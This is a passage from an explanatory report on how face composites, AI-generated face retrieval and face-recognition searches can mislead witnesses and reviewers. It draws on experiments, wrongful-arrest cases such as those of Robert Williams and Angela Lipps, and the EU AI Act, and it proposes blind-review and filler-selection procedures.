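| Picked a filler, with the culprit present | 0.96 (0.62 to 1.49) | 0.71 (0.51 to 1.00) |
| Picked anyone, with the culprit absent | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.28) | No outliers |

Both outlying results came from a 2005 paper by Wells and colleagues. In its first experiment, only 10% of those who had built a composite picked the culprit, against 84% of those who hadn't. When other researchers closely repeated that experiment, the figures were 98% and 100%. The replication is a good reason to distrust the original result, but leaving that result out makes a large difference to the overall estimate. In these studies, about 66% of people who hadn't built a composite picked the culprit. For people who had built one, the data are compatible with about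 59% to 73% if the outliers are excluded, but the true figure could be as low as 44% if they are included.

Building a composite may sometimes help witnesses identify the culprit. In a 2014 experiment by Davis and colleagues, 67% of the people who had built one picked the culprit, compared with 45% of those who hadn't. An older, smaller meta-analysis also found a benefit.

Tredoux and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, partly because the experiments were easier than real cases. The median delay between seeing the face and building the composite was eight minutes. Pike and colleagues used more realistic delays. They showed 245 people a film of a theft and had them return about two days later. Some then built a composite with EFIT-V or with E-FIT, an older system based on separate features, and the rest built none. At a lineup about three weeks later, neither system had a detectable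 effect on accuracy. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

Police therefore have no strong reason to stop asking witnesses for composites. This reassurance is harder to extend to IdentiFace. Tredoux and colleagues suggest that the older composites did little harm because they looked so unlike real faces that witnesses didn't confuse them with the person they had seen. A diffusion model removes much of that difference. Pike and colleagues mention three studies in which the target was itself a composite, so the two pictures looked equally real. In all three, the face people had built interfered with their memory of the target. IdentiFace retrieves a photograph of a real man, so the experiments on mugshots are a closer comparison than most of those on composites.

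A composite can also lead to a wrongful arrest without changing anyone's memory. Police arrested Kirk Bloodsworth largely because he resembled a composite of a suspected child murderer, and he spent nine years in prison before he was exonerated.

Research on composites made by other people is also relevant, because the witness didn't create the retrieved face either. Sporer and colleagues reviewed ten experiments, which reported their results too unevenly for a meta-analysis. The main danger they identify is a mix-up, in which the witness picks someone from the lineup because he looks like the composite. When the culprit was in the lineup, an average of 24% of people who had seen a misleading composite made this mistake, versus about 3% of those who had seen an accurate one or none. In two experiments without the culprit in the lineup, mix-ups rose from 2% to 16% and from 12% to 40%.

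Researchers made some of these composites misleading on purpose, by adding a moustache or changing the hair. The accurate ones did no measurable harm. A large experiment by Dekle in 2006 found that seeing a composite had no significant effect on identification, even when it looked more like an innocent person than the culprit. In another study, 56% of people who had seen a misleading composite picked the culprit, compared with 39% of the other participants, though that difference was not significant either.

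The harm was smaller when witnesses had described the culprit's face before seeing the composite, and it may have occurred only when they saw the composite shortly before the test. IdentiFace shows the witness a new photograph immediately before each editing decision. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, so the size of its effect on memory is unknown.

### Separating the witness from the search

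The simplest precaution is to show the witness only the generated face and send the retrieved person's image to an investigator in another room. On present evidence, this gives up no proven benefit, and police can still run a proper first lineup if that person becomes a suspect. The operator shouldn't see the image either. In many composite sessions, an operator controls the software under the witness's guidance, and one who has seen the retrieved image could steer her towards it, for example by asking whether the eyelids should be heavier.

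The witness should also finish the composite before anyone searches with it. She describes the suspect, builds the face and rates the likeness, and the program then locks that version so that the search results can't influence it. If the search produces nobody useful, the detective shouldn't ask her to adjust the locked face, because he now knows which changes would help. Another operator who hasn't seen the results could start a new composite with her from the original description.

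Systems that breed faces, such as EvoFIT, need a further change. EvoFIT could let the witness's favourite face contribute to the next generation without displaying it again, or it could use HAIFAI's method of collecting several rankings of unrelated faces before generating anything. Either change might make it slower to reach a good likeness, and a designer would have to measure whether it does.

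The program should save every version, including those the witness undid, along with the random noise, the marked regions and the wording of each edit. An investigator can then search separately with the first face, the last face and several others generated from the same description with different noise. If a man ranks first in only one of these searches, his rank may be due to chance. If he appears only after heavy editing, the investigator can use the saved versions to find which edits brought him into the results. If every search returns him, the result doesn't depend on the noise or the editing, but it still depends on one person's memory.

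Finally, developers should test these systems with people working only from memory. EvoFIT's first composites, made from memory, had a naming rate of about 10%, compared with 25% for a later set made with the photograph in view. Part of that gap came from a change of targets, since the first targets were mostly too old for a system built from young men's faces. Delay also matters. *The impact of forensic delay* (2026) reports that correct naming of feature-based composites fell sharply when people waited three to four hours before building them, and almost to nothing after a week.

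A fair trial of IdentiFace would remove the target from half of the databases and show the retrieved person to only a random half of the participants. The researchers could then count how often each group accepted the wrong man and how many people in each group could still pick the right one from a lineup.

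## Reviewing a ranked list of face-recognition candidates

Police could also search with the shop camera's blurred picture of the robber instead of a composite. An analyst then chooses among the candidates instead of a witness. She can compare the picture with each candidate side by side, so she doesn't depend on memory. The software can still sway her judgement, because it typically shows her which candidate it ranked first and often how highly it scored him. An officer who checks her choice may know what she chose, which could sway him too.

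### Is the picture good enough?

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face-recognition match. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) uses court documents to trace the search. Police had three stills from surveillance video of a theft, with few pixels on the face. They rated the quality as poor but searched anyway. Two algorithms compared the picture with about 49 million photographs, and each returned 243 candidates. Williams's expired driver's licence photograph came ninth on one list and was missing from the other. His current licence photograph was also in the collection but appeared on neither list. An analyst chose Williams and reported that several of his features matched the picture.

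Even a strict face-recognition algorithm finds many lookalikes in a very large gallery. If its threshold wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, a search of 49 million photographs would produce about 4,900 false matches.

To find out how much detail a reviewer needs, Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of mugshots. They kept one photograph in each pair sharp and shrank the other until the pupils were only 5 to 30 pixels apart, then enlarged it again. They chose pairs that were hard for an algorithm, since those are the kind a search returns. The table scores certainty as 1 for a plain yes or no, 0.5 for "probably" and 0 for "unsure".

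| Pixels between the pupils | People's accuracy | People's certainty | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

People's accuracy fell by 30 points, but their certainty fell by less than nine. The researchers counted "unsure" as an error, so 35.9% doesn't mean people did worse than guessing. The algorithm, a version of the widely used ArcFace model, did far better until the last step. At that step, it accepted 21 of the 32 pairs that showed different people, at a threshold meant to accept one such pair in 10,000.

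The images were standard police portraits, apart from being shrunk. Real footage also has odd angles, bad light and motion blur, so 95% accuracy at ten pixels probably overstates the accuracy to expect from security cameras. That figure is also for judging one pair at a time, which is much easier than finding one person among millions.

A police force can set a minimum image quality for searches. Merino and colleagues quote a US forensic standards body's advice that systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. At 30 pixels, untrained people were still wrong a third of the time.

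Before she sees any candidates, the analyst should also write down what she can see in the picture. If she can't make out the shape of the robber's ears, she should record that. Williams's analyst found matching features in a poor-quality picture. A description written before the search would have shown which of those features the analyst could see without comparing the picture to his photograph.

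### Edited pictures

Many systems let the analyst edit the probe before searching. In a 2023 article for the NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, Clare Garvie lists edits that police have made in real investigations. They have pasted another person's eyes over a suspect's closed ones and replaced an open mouth and chin with the lower half of a face from the internet. They have also merged poor pictures of two different people to search for one of them, and used 3D software to turn a face towards the camera.

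Such an edit can create a loop. Suppose the shop's picture doesn't show the robber's mouth clearly, and the analyst borrows a mouth from another photograph. The software then ranks men with a similar mouth higher. When she compares the top candidate with the edited picture, the mouth matches, and she may count that as a reason to choose him.

Automatically editing photographs can also make identification less accurate. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, built lineups of six photographs, one of the person they were searching for and five of the most similar strangers. ArcFace ranked the right photograph first in 89.7% of lineups. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% after a program turned the lineup faces to the front, and to 43.4% after a 3D reconstruction. With the reconstruction, the accuracy of a second model, FaceNet, fell from 76.9% to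 25%, compared with 17% for guessing. The reconstructed faces still looked plausible, so a reviewer would have had little warning of the errors.

Selective editing did better. Norman and Farid trained a model to predict which lineups would fail and applied a two-step restoration only to those. The restoration moved the right face into first place in 221 of the 3,178 lineups that had really failed, and produced a wrong match in 31 of the 292 that the model had flagged by mistake. It gained about seven right answers for each one lost. However, the researchers edited the lineup photographs, not the probe, and the right person was always in the lineup. The result gives some support for using a tested tool with a rule for when to apply it, but none for editing a probe by hand.

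She should therefore search with the original first and save every edited version. Whichever version produced the list, she should compare the candidates only with the original.

### Choosing from the list

The reviewer is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but most people are poor at this. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested 36 students on lists from a real passport system. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight closest. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. The students had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

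Reviewers were right 45% of the time for adult faces, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. Someone who said "not there" every time would have scored about 50%.

In an earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people made errors on only 30% of lineups, although each had ten faces. Those photographs were taken minutes apart, whereas the adult passport photographs in White and colleagues' study were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But that gap can't explain the errors on lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that software searching a million faces finds better lookalikes than a researcher can find in a small collection. A larger gallery therefore makes both the search and the human check harder.

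In a second experiment, the researchers tested 24 passport officers whose job included reviewing such lists, seven specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people. Everyone had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Untrained people | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 69.1% |

The officers averaged eight years in the job and checked about 60 lists a day, yet they did no better than people with no experience. Length of service didn't predict accuracy among the officers or the examiners. Accuracy among individual passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing reviewers by testing them, which an agency can do cheaply.

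The examiners' advantage came from picking fewer wrong people. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as anyone else to say the applicant wasn't there. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the experiment can't show whether training produced it or people with a talent for faces had become examiners. Examiners on a criminal case would also have much longer than 18 seconds.

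A longer list gives a reviewer more strangers to choose from. If she had a 2% chance of accepting any one stranger as a match, she would accept at least one about 15% of the time on a list of eight and 99% of the time on a list of 243. The real increase would be smaller, because faces further down the list resemble the probe less. But a very short list omits a culprit whom the software ranks low. An agency can run test searches with known answers, find the point at which extra places add few true matches, and cut the list there.

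### Ranks, scores and labels

White and colleagues shuffled the eight faces, so their reviewers made all these errors without seeing a ranking. Itiel Dror and colleagues tested the effect of rank on fingerprint examiners, who work from similar lists, in *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2011). They gave 23 examiners 3,680 computer-generated lists as part of their normal casework and moved the matching print up or down the list. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the matching print was further down. The matching print's position also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive.

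A reviewer looking at faces could make the same mistake, though she doesn't need a high rank to go wrong. Williams was ninth.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested a more direct influence, giving people an answer. The researchers showed volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", attributed to a computer or to another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no real information. The researchers analysed answers from 343 people.

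| Label | Said "same" when it was the same person | Said "same" when it was two people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Two explanations were possible. The labels might have distracted people from the faces, or people might have looked just as carefully but demanded less evidence before agreeing. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates the two:

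sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

The hit rate is the first column of percentages and the false-positive rate is the second. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells the pairs apart, and the criterion measures how much resemblance they need before they say "same". Sensitivity was 1.24 with a "same" label and 1.38 with a "different" label, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion was 0.05 with a "same" label and 0.27 with a "different" label, a difference outside the margin of error. People could tell the pairs apart equally well with either label, but they required less resemblance when the label said "same".

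The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's. An agency therefore can't solve the problem by warning staff only about software.

If the software is usually right, a reviewer who follows its labels will usually be right too, and an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann found that correct labels improved accuracy. But the agency employs her to catch the software's mistakes, and a wrong "same" label makes her more likely to approve one.

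The volunteers were members of the public who judged single pairs and usually finished the whole task within 15 minutes, so the size of the effect on trained examiners is uncertain. There is still a good case for shuffling the candidates and hiding the software's scores until the analyst has recorded her judgement. The direct evidence is stronger for hiding a stated result than for hiding ranks, since Dror and colleagues moved prints within a list but didn't compare that list with an unranked one. The display should also omit criminal records. Garvie warns that some systems show arrest histories beside the photographs, which may lead an officer to match the crime to the record instead of matching the faces.

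### Searching again until a face fits

If nobody on the first list looks right, the analyst can try another frame, edit the picture or search another database. Garvie described an extreme case in an earlier report for Georgetown University, *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). New York police searched with a pixelated picture of a man who had apparently stolen beer, and got no useful match. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked someone from the new list, and officers arrested him.

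This is a selection feedback loop in which the investigator, rather than a witness, makes the selections. When she rejects a list, she changes the probe and gets a new list. She stops when she sees a plausible face, whether or not the culprit is in the gallery.

Suppose the robber isn't in the gallery, and each search has a 10% chance of returning a stranger whom the analyst would accept. The chance that she accepts someone within k searches is

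q = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

If the robber had an even chance of being in the gallery, and she was certain to find him if he was there, a face she accepts is his with probability 1 / (1 + q), as in the earlier example of an absent target.

| Searches allowed | Chance of accepting a stranger, if the robber is absent | Chance that an accepted face is the robber's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91% |
| 3 | 27% | 79% |
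| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |

Searches with edited copies of one picture would return many of the same faces, so the risk would rise more slowly than this. But an analyst who has failed nine times may accept a weaker resemblance on the tenth search.

The last column applies to a detective who knows how many searches the rules allowed but not which one produced the match. He could learn much more from a log showing which search it was. In this simplified example, the first search would have found the robber if he were in the gallery, so a face that first appears on the tenth search must be someone else's. In real searches, a bad first frame can miss the right man, but a face that appears only after nine failed searches still deserves less trust than one found on the first.

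Some repeat searches are sensible. If the camera recorded the robber from three angles, the analyst can choose one good frame from each before she starts. She then searches with all three and reports all three lists, so she can't stop at the first list she likes. Any further search should require a written reason and approval from someone who hasn't seen the earlier candidates.

The report to the detective should list every search she ran, the picture and database used in each, and whether it returned the person she chose. In Williams's case, it would have shown that one of his two photographs appeared on one of two lists. This would have made the match look much weaker, though it wouldn't have cleared him, because a poor probe gives erratic results. Garvie notes that few if any agencies have rules for keeping such records, so the defence may find that the candidate list no longer exists.

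### The arrest of Angela Lipps

The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists Angela Lipps among people US police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. Her case shows that a human check may add little once an investigator has a name.

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the cards through Clearview AI's software. The software returned a social media photograph of Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, Fargo detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures of the thief. They therefore believed the software had linked Lipps to the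 woman in the bank, when it had linked her only to the picture on a fake card.

A Fargo detective then compared the match with Lipps's social media and driver's licence photographs, according to Particle.news' summary of the charging documents in *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. The licence and social media pictures both show Lipps, so agreement between them confirms only that the account is hers. In a useful check, someone unaware of the match would have compared her with the surveillance pictures. Lipps says in her lawsuit that the woman in the footage had different features and a different build, and lacked Lipps's neck tattoo.

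The lawsuit also alleges that West Fargo police reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. If so, Lipps went to jail because another department sought charges on the same evidence.

US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025. She spent nearly six months in custody, though part of her time in a Tennessee jail was also for unrelated probation violations. After she reached North Dakota, her lawyer produced bank records that supported her account that she was in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. Checking these records before the arrest could have exposed the error, because they were evidence independent of her appearance.

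Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, their chief apologised, as MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports, and the department stopped using West Fargo's results. Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. Both deny that the detective presented the match as a positive identification, and they say investigators also used other methods. The city admits that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. By 2 December 2026, the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

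### Combining a person with an algorithm

People and software can still be more accurate together than apart. In a 2018 study that NIST describes, 184 people, including 87 professional facial examiners, rated how likely it was that each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. The researchers also ran four algorithms on the same pairs. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than either alone or two examiners combined.

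The gain depends on the two making different mistakes. Suppose that two judges are equally good, and that each judgement is a mixture of real resemblance and random error. If someone averages their ratings, the sensitivity of the average is

combined sensitivity = single sensitivity × √(2 / (1 + r))

where r is the correlation between their errors. Howard and colleagues' unlabelled volunteers had a sensitivity of 1.39, which corresponds to about 76% correct for someone with no leaning either way. Two such judges with unrelated errors would reach about 84%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would reach 79%. If they always made the same errors, the second judge would add nothing.

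The examiners in the NIST study rated the faces themselves, and the researchers combined those ratings with the algorithm's scores afterwards. If an analyst sees the algorithm's score first, her rating moves towards it, so averaging the two counts the score twice. This is the same mistake as treating a witness's repeated choice as new evidence. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners could decide independently and a third party could combine the results.

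The study used 20 pairs fixed in advance, whereas a search selects a candidate because his score is high. Among 49 million photographs, some stranger will score highly by chance. Whoever combines the results should therefore compare the candidate's score with the best score that a gallery of strangers usually produces. A second algorithm that was not used in the search can provide a more independent score, though the two algorithms may still confuse the same faces.

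NIST said in 2018 that forensic casework didn't yet combine examiners and algorithms in this way, and the study didn't test this in casework. In 2025, Merino and colleagues found no evidence that agencies combine judgements in practice.

### A second reviewer

Many agencies could more easily add a second reviewer. Howard and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Volunteers who saw no label judged two strangers to be the same person 19% of the time. If two reviewers' errors were independent, both would make this mistake on the same pair only 3.6% of the time. If the second reviewer learned that the first had said "same", her error rate would rise to 25%, and both would be wrong 4.8% of the time.

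A blind review removes the influence of the first reviewer's opinion but not an innocent candidate's resemblance to the culprit, which is probably a bigger problem. Suppose that half of all pairs of strangers are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are lookalikes, with a 33% error rate. The average is still 19%, but two reviewers who never communicate would both be wrong about 5.6% of the time, because they tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. For lookalikes alone, the figure is 11%, and a face search returns mostly lookalikes.

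Discussion doesn't remove the shared errors either. Howard and colleagues cite an experiment by Dowsett and Burton in which working in pairs improved face matching, but the pairs did no better than their more accurate member, or fell short of what two people with independent errors should achieve. Reviewers should therefore write down their answers before they talk.

Keeping the second reviewer blind also takes some care. If the analyst sends her one candidate to check, the request implies that someone thinks he matches. She should instead receive the original picture with several faces from the candidate list, in random order and without scores, and with "none of these" as a normal answer. The set should sometimes leave out the first reviewer's choice, so that she can't assume there is a match to find. If she picks someone else or nobody, the analyst should report the disagreement and not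 ask her to look again. None of the experiments above compared blind and informed second reviewers in police work, so the case for this arrangement rests on the effect of labels and the arithmetic of independent errors.

The European Union's AI Act will prohibit anyone from acting on an identification from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article includes no measure of competence, and the passport officers in White and colleagues' study would presumably have seemed qualified. The rule also has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

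After a change to the Act in July 2026, the requirement will apply to biometric systems from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market by then generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate provision covers systems meant for public authorities.

Article 14 doesn't require the second check to be blind. The word "separately" suggests that each person must make their own judgement, but the text doesn't restrict what either may know beforehand. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the two people may include the system's operator. An analyst who picked the top-ranked candidate could therefore count as the first verifier, and a colleague who knows her choice could arguably count as the second. A police force that wants a blind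 check will have to write one into its own procedures.

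## Putting a machine-found suspect before an eyewitness

Suppose both reviewers choose the same man from the search with the shop camera's picture. The detective may now want to show him in a lineup to a customer who also saw the robber and hasn't looked at any photographs. If she picks him, her choice and the computer match will both depend on his face, so they won't be independent reasons to suspect him, even though they will seem to be. The software ranked him highly because he resembles the person in the picture. If he is innocent, the same resemblance may lead the customer to pick him.

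An innocent person who comes under suspicion in this way is a lookalike suspect. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, a slide presentation by the psychologist Fitzgerald (2026), contrasts this error with a false fingerprint match. Investigators of the Madrid train bombings wrongly matched Ouhnane Daoud's fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield. Two people with similar fingerprints have no particular reason to have similar faces, so a witness who had seen Daoud would have had no special reason to pick Mayfield from a lineup, and the lineup could have exposed the mistake. A lineup is much more likely to repeat the mistake after a false face match, because the suspect looks like the culprit.

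Lookalikes could mislead witnesses long before police had face recognition. A court convicted Richard Jones of armed robbery in 2000, and he spent nearly two decades in prison. Other prisoners told him he looked just like a man named Richard Amos, who turned out to have lived at an address involved in the crime. The witness who had identified Jones couldn't tell the two men apart in side-by-side pictures. Every face search now gives police a list of possible doubles. Rouse argues in the law review article *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* that police used to be very unlikely to put a double as close as Jones in a lineup by chance.

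### What an identification is worth

Suppose that witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a lineup 50% of the time. They pick an ordinary innocent suspect, whom police found through something like a fingerprint, 5% of the time, and a lookalike 25% of the time. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the lineup, Bayes' rule gives the probability that he is guilty once a witness has picked him:

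ordinary suspect: 50 / (50 + 5) = 91%

suspect found by his face: 50 / (50 + 25) = 67%

Even if the witness, her memory and her confidence are the same in both cases, her choice is weaker evidence in the second because she would have been more likely to pick an innocent suspect.

Even odds of guilt may also be too high. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, written for Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit, argues that when a match comes from a huge database of mostly innocent people, the starting probability of guilt is low. The table shows how much the starting probability matters.

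| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After an identification, if an innocent suspect would be ordinary | After an identification, if an innocent suspect would be a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

If police found the suspect through a face match and he had only a 10% chance of being guilty before the lineup, he is still probably innocent after the witness picks him. In the last row, the identification adds little because other evidence already makes a strong case. In this example, even a lineup run without mistakes can't turn a weak face match into a strong case.

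A witness's failure to pick the suspect is also evidence. It lowers a 50% probability of guilt to 40%, because witnesses would fail to pick half of guilty suspects and three quarters of innocent lookalikes. An investigator who treats a pick as confirmation but blames a failure to pick on bad memory is using only the evidence against the suspect.

A second witness helps less when some lookalikes resemble the culprit more closely than others, because both witnesses are then more likely to make the same mistake. If their errors were independent, both would pick the same lookalike 6.25% of the time, and the second identification would raise the probability of guilt from 67% to 80%. But suppose that half of the lookalikes attract 45% of witnesses and the rest only 5%, which still averages 25%. Both witnesses then pick the same lookalike about 10% of the time, and the probability of guilt reaches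 only 71%. This can happen even if the witnesses never spoke to each other, because they saw the same culprit and then the same lookalike.

Kovera notes that several witnesses had identified the same innocent suspect in 32% of the mistaken-identification cases in the Innocence Project's database of people cleared by DNA evidence. Five witnesses identified Kirk Bloodsworth, whom police had arrested largely because he resembled a composite. Fitzgerald gives the example of Thomas Haynesworth, who came under suspicion when a victim identified him on the street. Four other victims then picked him from lineups.

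### Larger databases find closer lookalikes

Argueta and colleagues tested how gallery size affects a lineup, using 104 students and police photographs of black men. Each student studied a photograph of one man, then sorted eight more until they had separated four pictures of him from four of other men. After a break, the student looked at six photographs one at a time. In most lineups the man was missing, and the "suspect" was the person face-recognition software had ranked closest to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. For each man, the five fillers stayed the same whichever suspect appeared.

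| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man the student had studied | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Top match from 500 images | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Top match from 5,000 images | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Top match from 24,000 images | 20% | 42% | 38% |

If the suspect had an even chance of being guilty before the lineup, these rates would mean that an identified suspect was guilty 87% of the time with the smallest gallery and 73% with the largest. In the last row, 20% of the students picked the suspect, compared with about 8% for the average filler. The fillers seemed reasonable choices, since they were the 21st to 25th closest remaining matches in the 5,000-image gallery. But the software rated the suspect from the largest gallery as much more similar to the missing man than the suspects from the smaller ones.

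The paper also concludes that larger galleries make people more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. People who picked someone from the lineups based on the largest gallery rated their confidence 6.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.4 for the middle gallery and 5.8 for the smallest. Only the difference between the largest and middle galleries was statistically significant, and the averages include people who picked fillers.

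The experiment used only eight target faces, and the students had studied them minutes earlier. The 73% is a rough estimate, because different students saw the lineups that drew on the largest gallery and the lineups that included the culprit. The search in the Williams case covered about 49 million photographs, and a gallery of that size should contain closer lookalikes. No experiment has measured how often witnesses would pick them, but the limit is probably the rate at which they pick the culprit, about 55% here. Witnesses would pick a perfect double that often, and an identification would then provide no evidence.

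In police work, an analyst usually chooses from the candidate list instead of automatically taking the top match. Argueta and colleagues doubt that the analyst's choice would remove the effect, because a larger gallery makes all the leading candidates look more like the probe.

### Choosing the fillers

A lineup protects an innocent suspect by giving a mistaken witness other people, called fillers, to pick. If all six people in a lineup fit the witness's memory equally well, a guess will pick the suspect only one time in six. Police usually choose fillers who look like the suspect or who fit the witness's description of the culprit, and as many as a third of US departments try to find fillers who look as much like the suspect as possible.

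In *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups*, Colloff, Wilson and colleagues (2021) took 328 photographs that fitted a description of the culprit and chose fillers from them who otherwise looked unlike the suspect. More than 10,000 people watched a video of a laptop theft and then viewed a six-person lineup. Compared with fillers who closely resembled the suspect, the less similar ones raised correct identifications by about 10% and left false identifications of an innocent suspect almost unchanged. Because all the fillers fitted the description, the study did not directly compare matching fillers to the description with matching them to the suspect. It suggests that once fillers fit the description, making them look more like the suspect can hinder a good witness without protecting an innocent suspect.

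The experiment may not apply to a suspect found by his face, and the model behind it shows why. Suppose a face has 20 features, each with five possible forms, and the witness remembers all 20 but mentions only five to the police. A guilty suspect matches her memory on all 20. A filler matches on the five she mentioned and, by chance, on about three of the other 15, so about eight in total. An ordinary innocent suspect also matches on about eight, so he doesn't stand out. But a face search might find an innocent man who matches on 14. He would match on about six more features than the fillers, half the guilty man's lead, even though everyone in the lineup fits her description.

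*A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* makes the same point in general terms. A lineup can be fair whether its faces are very alike or very different, as long as they all match the witness's memory equally strongly. If the suspect's face matches that memory better than the fillers' do, the witness will pick him more often.

Colloff and colleagues accept that their method should put innocent lookalikes at greater risk. They compare it with good lighting, which would also make a lookalike stand out, and point out that nobody would hold lineups in dim light to protect these rare people. This argument is good for ordinary cases but much weaker after a face search, because an innocent suspect is then likely to be a lookalike. The advantage in ordinary cases isn't settled either. McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect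 of suspect-filler similarity*, found no benefit from using fillers who looked unlike the suspect.

In the third experiment of *The single lineup paradigm* (Oriet and Fitzgerald, 2017), 356 people watched a ten-second video of a man, the culprit, and then viewed a lineup. The suspect was either the culprit or a lookalike whom many judges had grouped with him when sorting faces by similarity. The researchers chose fillers who looked either like or unlike the suspect in some lineups, and either like or unlike the culprit in others. The last column below assumes that the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent.

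| Fillers | Guilty suspect picked | Innocent lookalike picked | Chance that a picked suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the suspect | 77% | 26% | 75% |
| Like the suspect | 60% | 21% | 74% |
| Unlike the culprit | 77% | 35% | 69% |
| Like the culprit | 60% | 8% | 88% |

Making the fillers look more like an innocent suspect reduced mistaken identifications of him only from 26% to 21%, a drop within the margin of error. Making them look more like the culprit reduced the rate from 35% to 8%. Matching fillers to the suspect does little to protect him because a lookalike shares only some of the culprit's features. If the robber and the lookalike both have heavy eyebrows but only the lookalike has a dimpled chin, police may find fillers with dimpled chins. Those fillers don't resemble the man the customer remembers, so she seldom picks one of them by mistake instead of the suspect.

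When two men look alike, witnesses may mistake one for the other more often than the reverse. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people who had seen the first of two similar men often picked the second, but only about 5% of those who had seen the second picked the first. Oriet and Fitzgerald suggest that the second man may have had a memorable feature, such as piercing eyes, that the first man lacked. A similarity score can't show which feature a witness will remember.

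Police normally can't choose fillers to match the culprit, because they don't know what he looks like. After a face search, they have a picture of him. The detective could choose fillers who resemble the man in the camera picture as closely as the suspect does, perhaps from the same candidate list. This would make the customer's task harder even if the suspect is guilty, as the drop from 77% to 60% suggests. The detective would also have to confirm that each filler was innocent, for instance by checking that he was in prison that day. If the detective took the real robber from the list as a filler and the customer picked him, police would dismiss a correct identification as a mistake.

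Nobody has tested this with real searches, and a blurred picture might not show enough detail to choose good fillers. Leaving the choice to software could cause other errors. *Is eyewitness memory better when a Face Recognition System selects the lineup* (2025), a University of Bristol thesis with 3,000 participants, found that lineups relying on software's measure of similarity produced more false identifications than lineups composed by people, at every level of similarity. *Does filler database size influence identification accuracy?* (2018) raises the opposite concern, that software searching a large database could find fillers too similar to the suspect. A person should check the final set, though even with good fillers, a lookalike suspect is at greater risk of being misidentified than an ordinary one.

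### Two arrests in Detroit

In Williams's case, Detroit police showed the lineup to a security contractor who had watched surveillance video of the theft but wasn't an eyewitness. Someone had taken about $3,800 worth of goods from a shop in October 2018. Nearly ten months later, the contractor looked at six photographs while keeping a still from the video in view. Kovera reports that the lead detective had told her that face recognition had produced a suspect, and that he stayed in the room. After seven minutes, she chose Williams.

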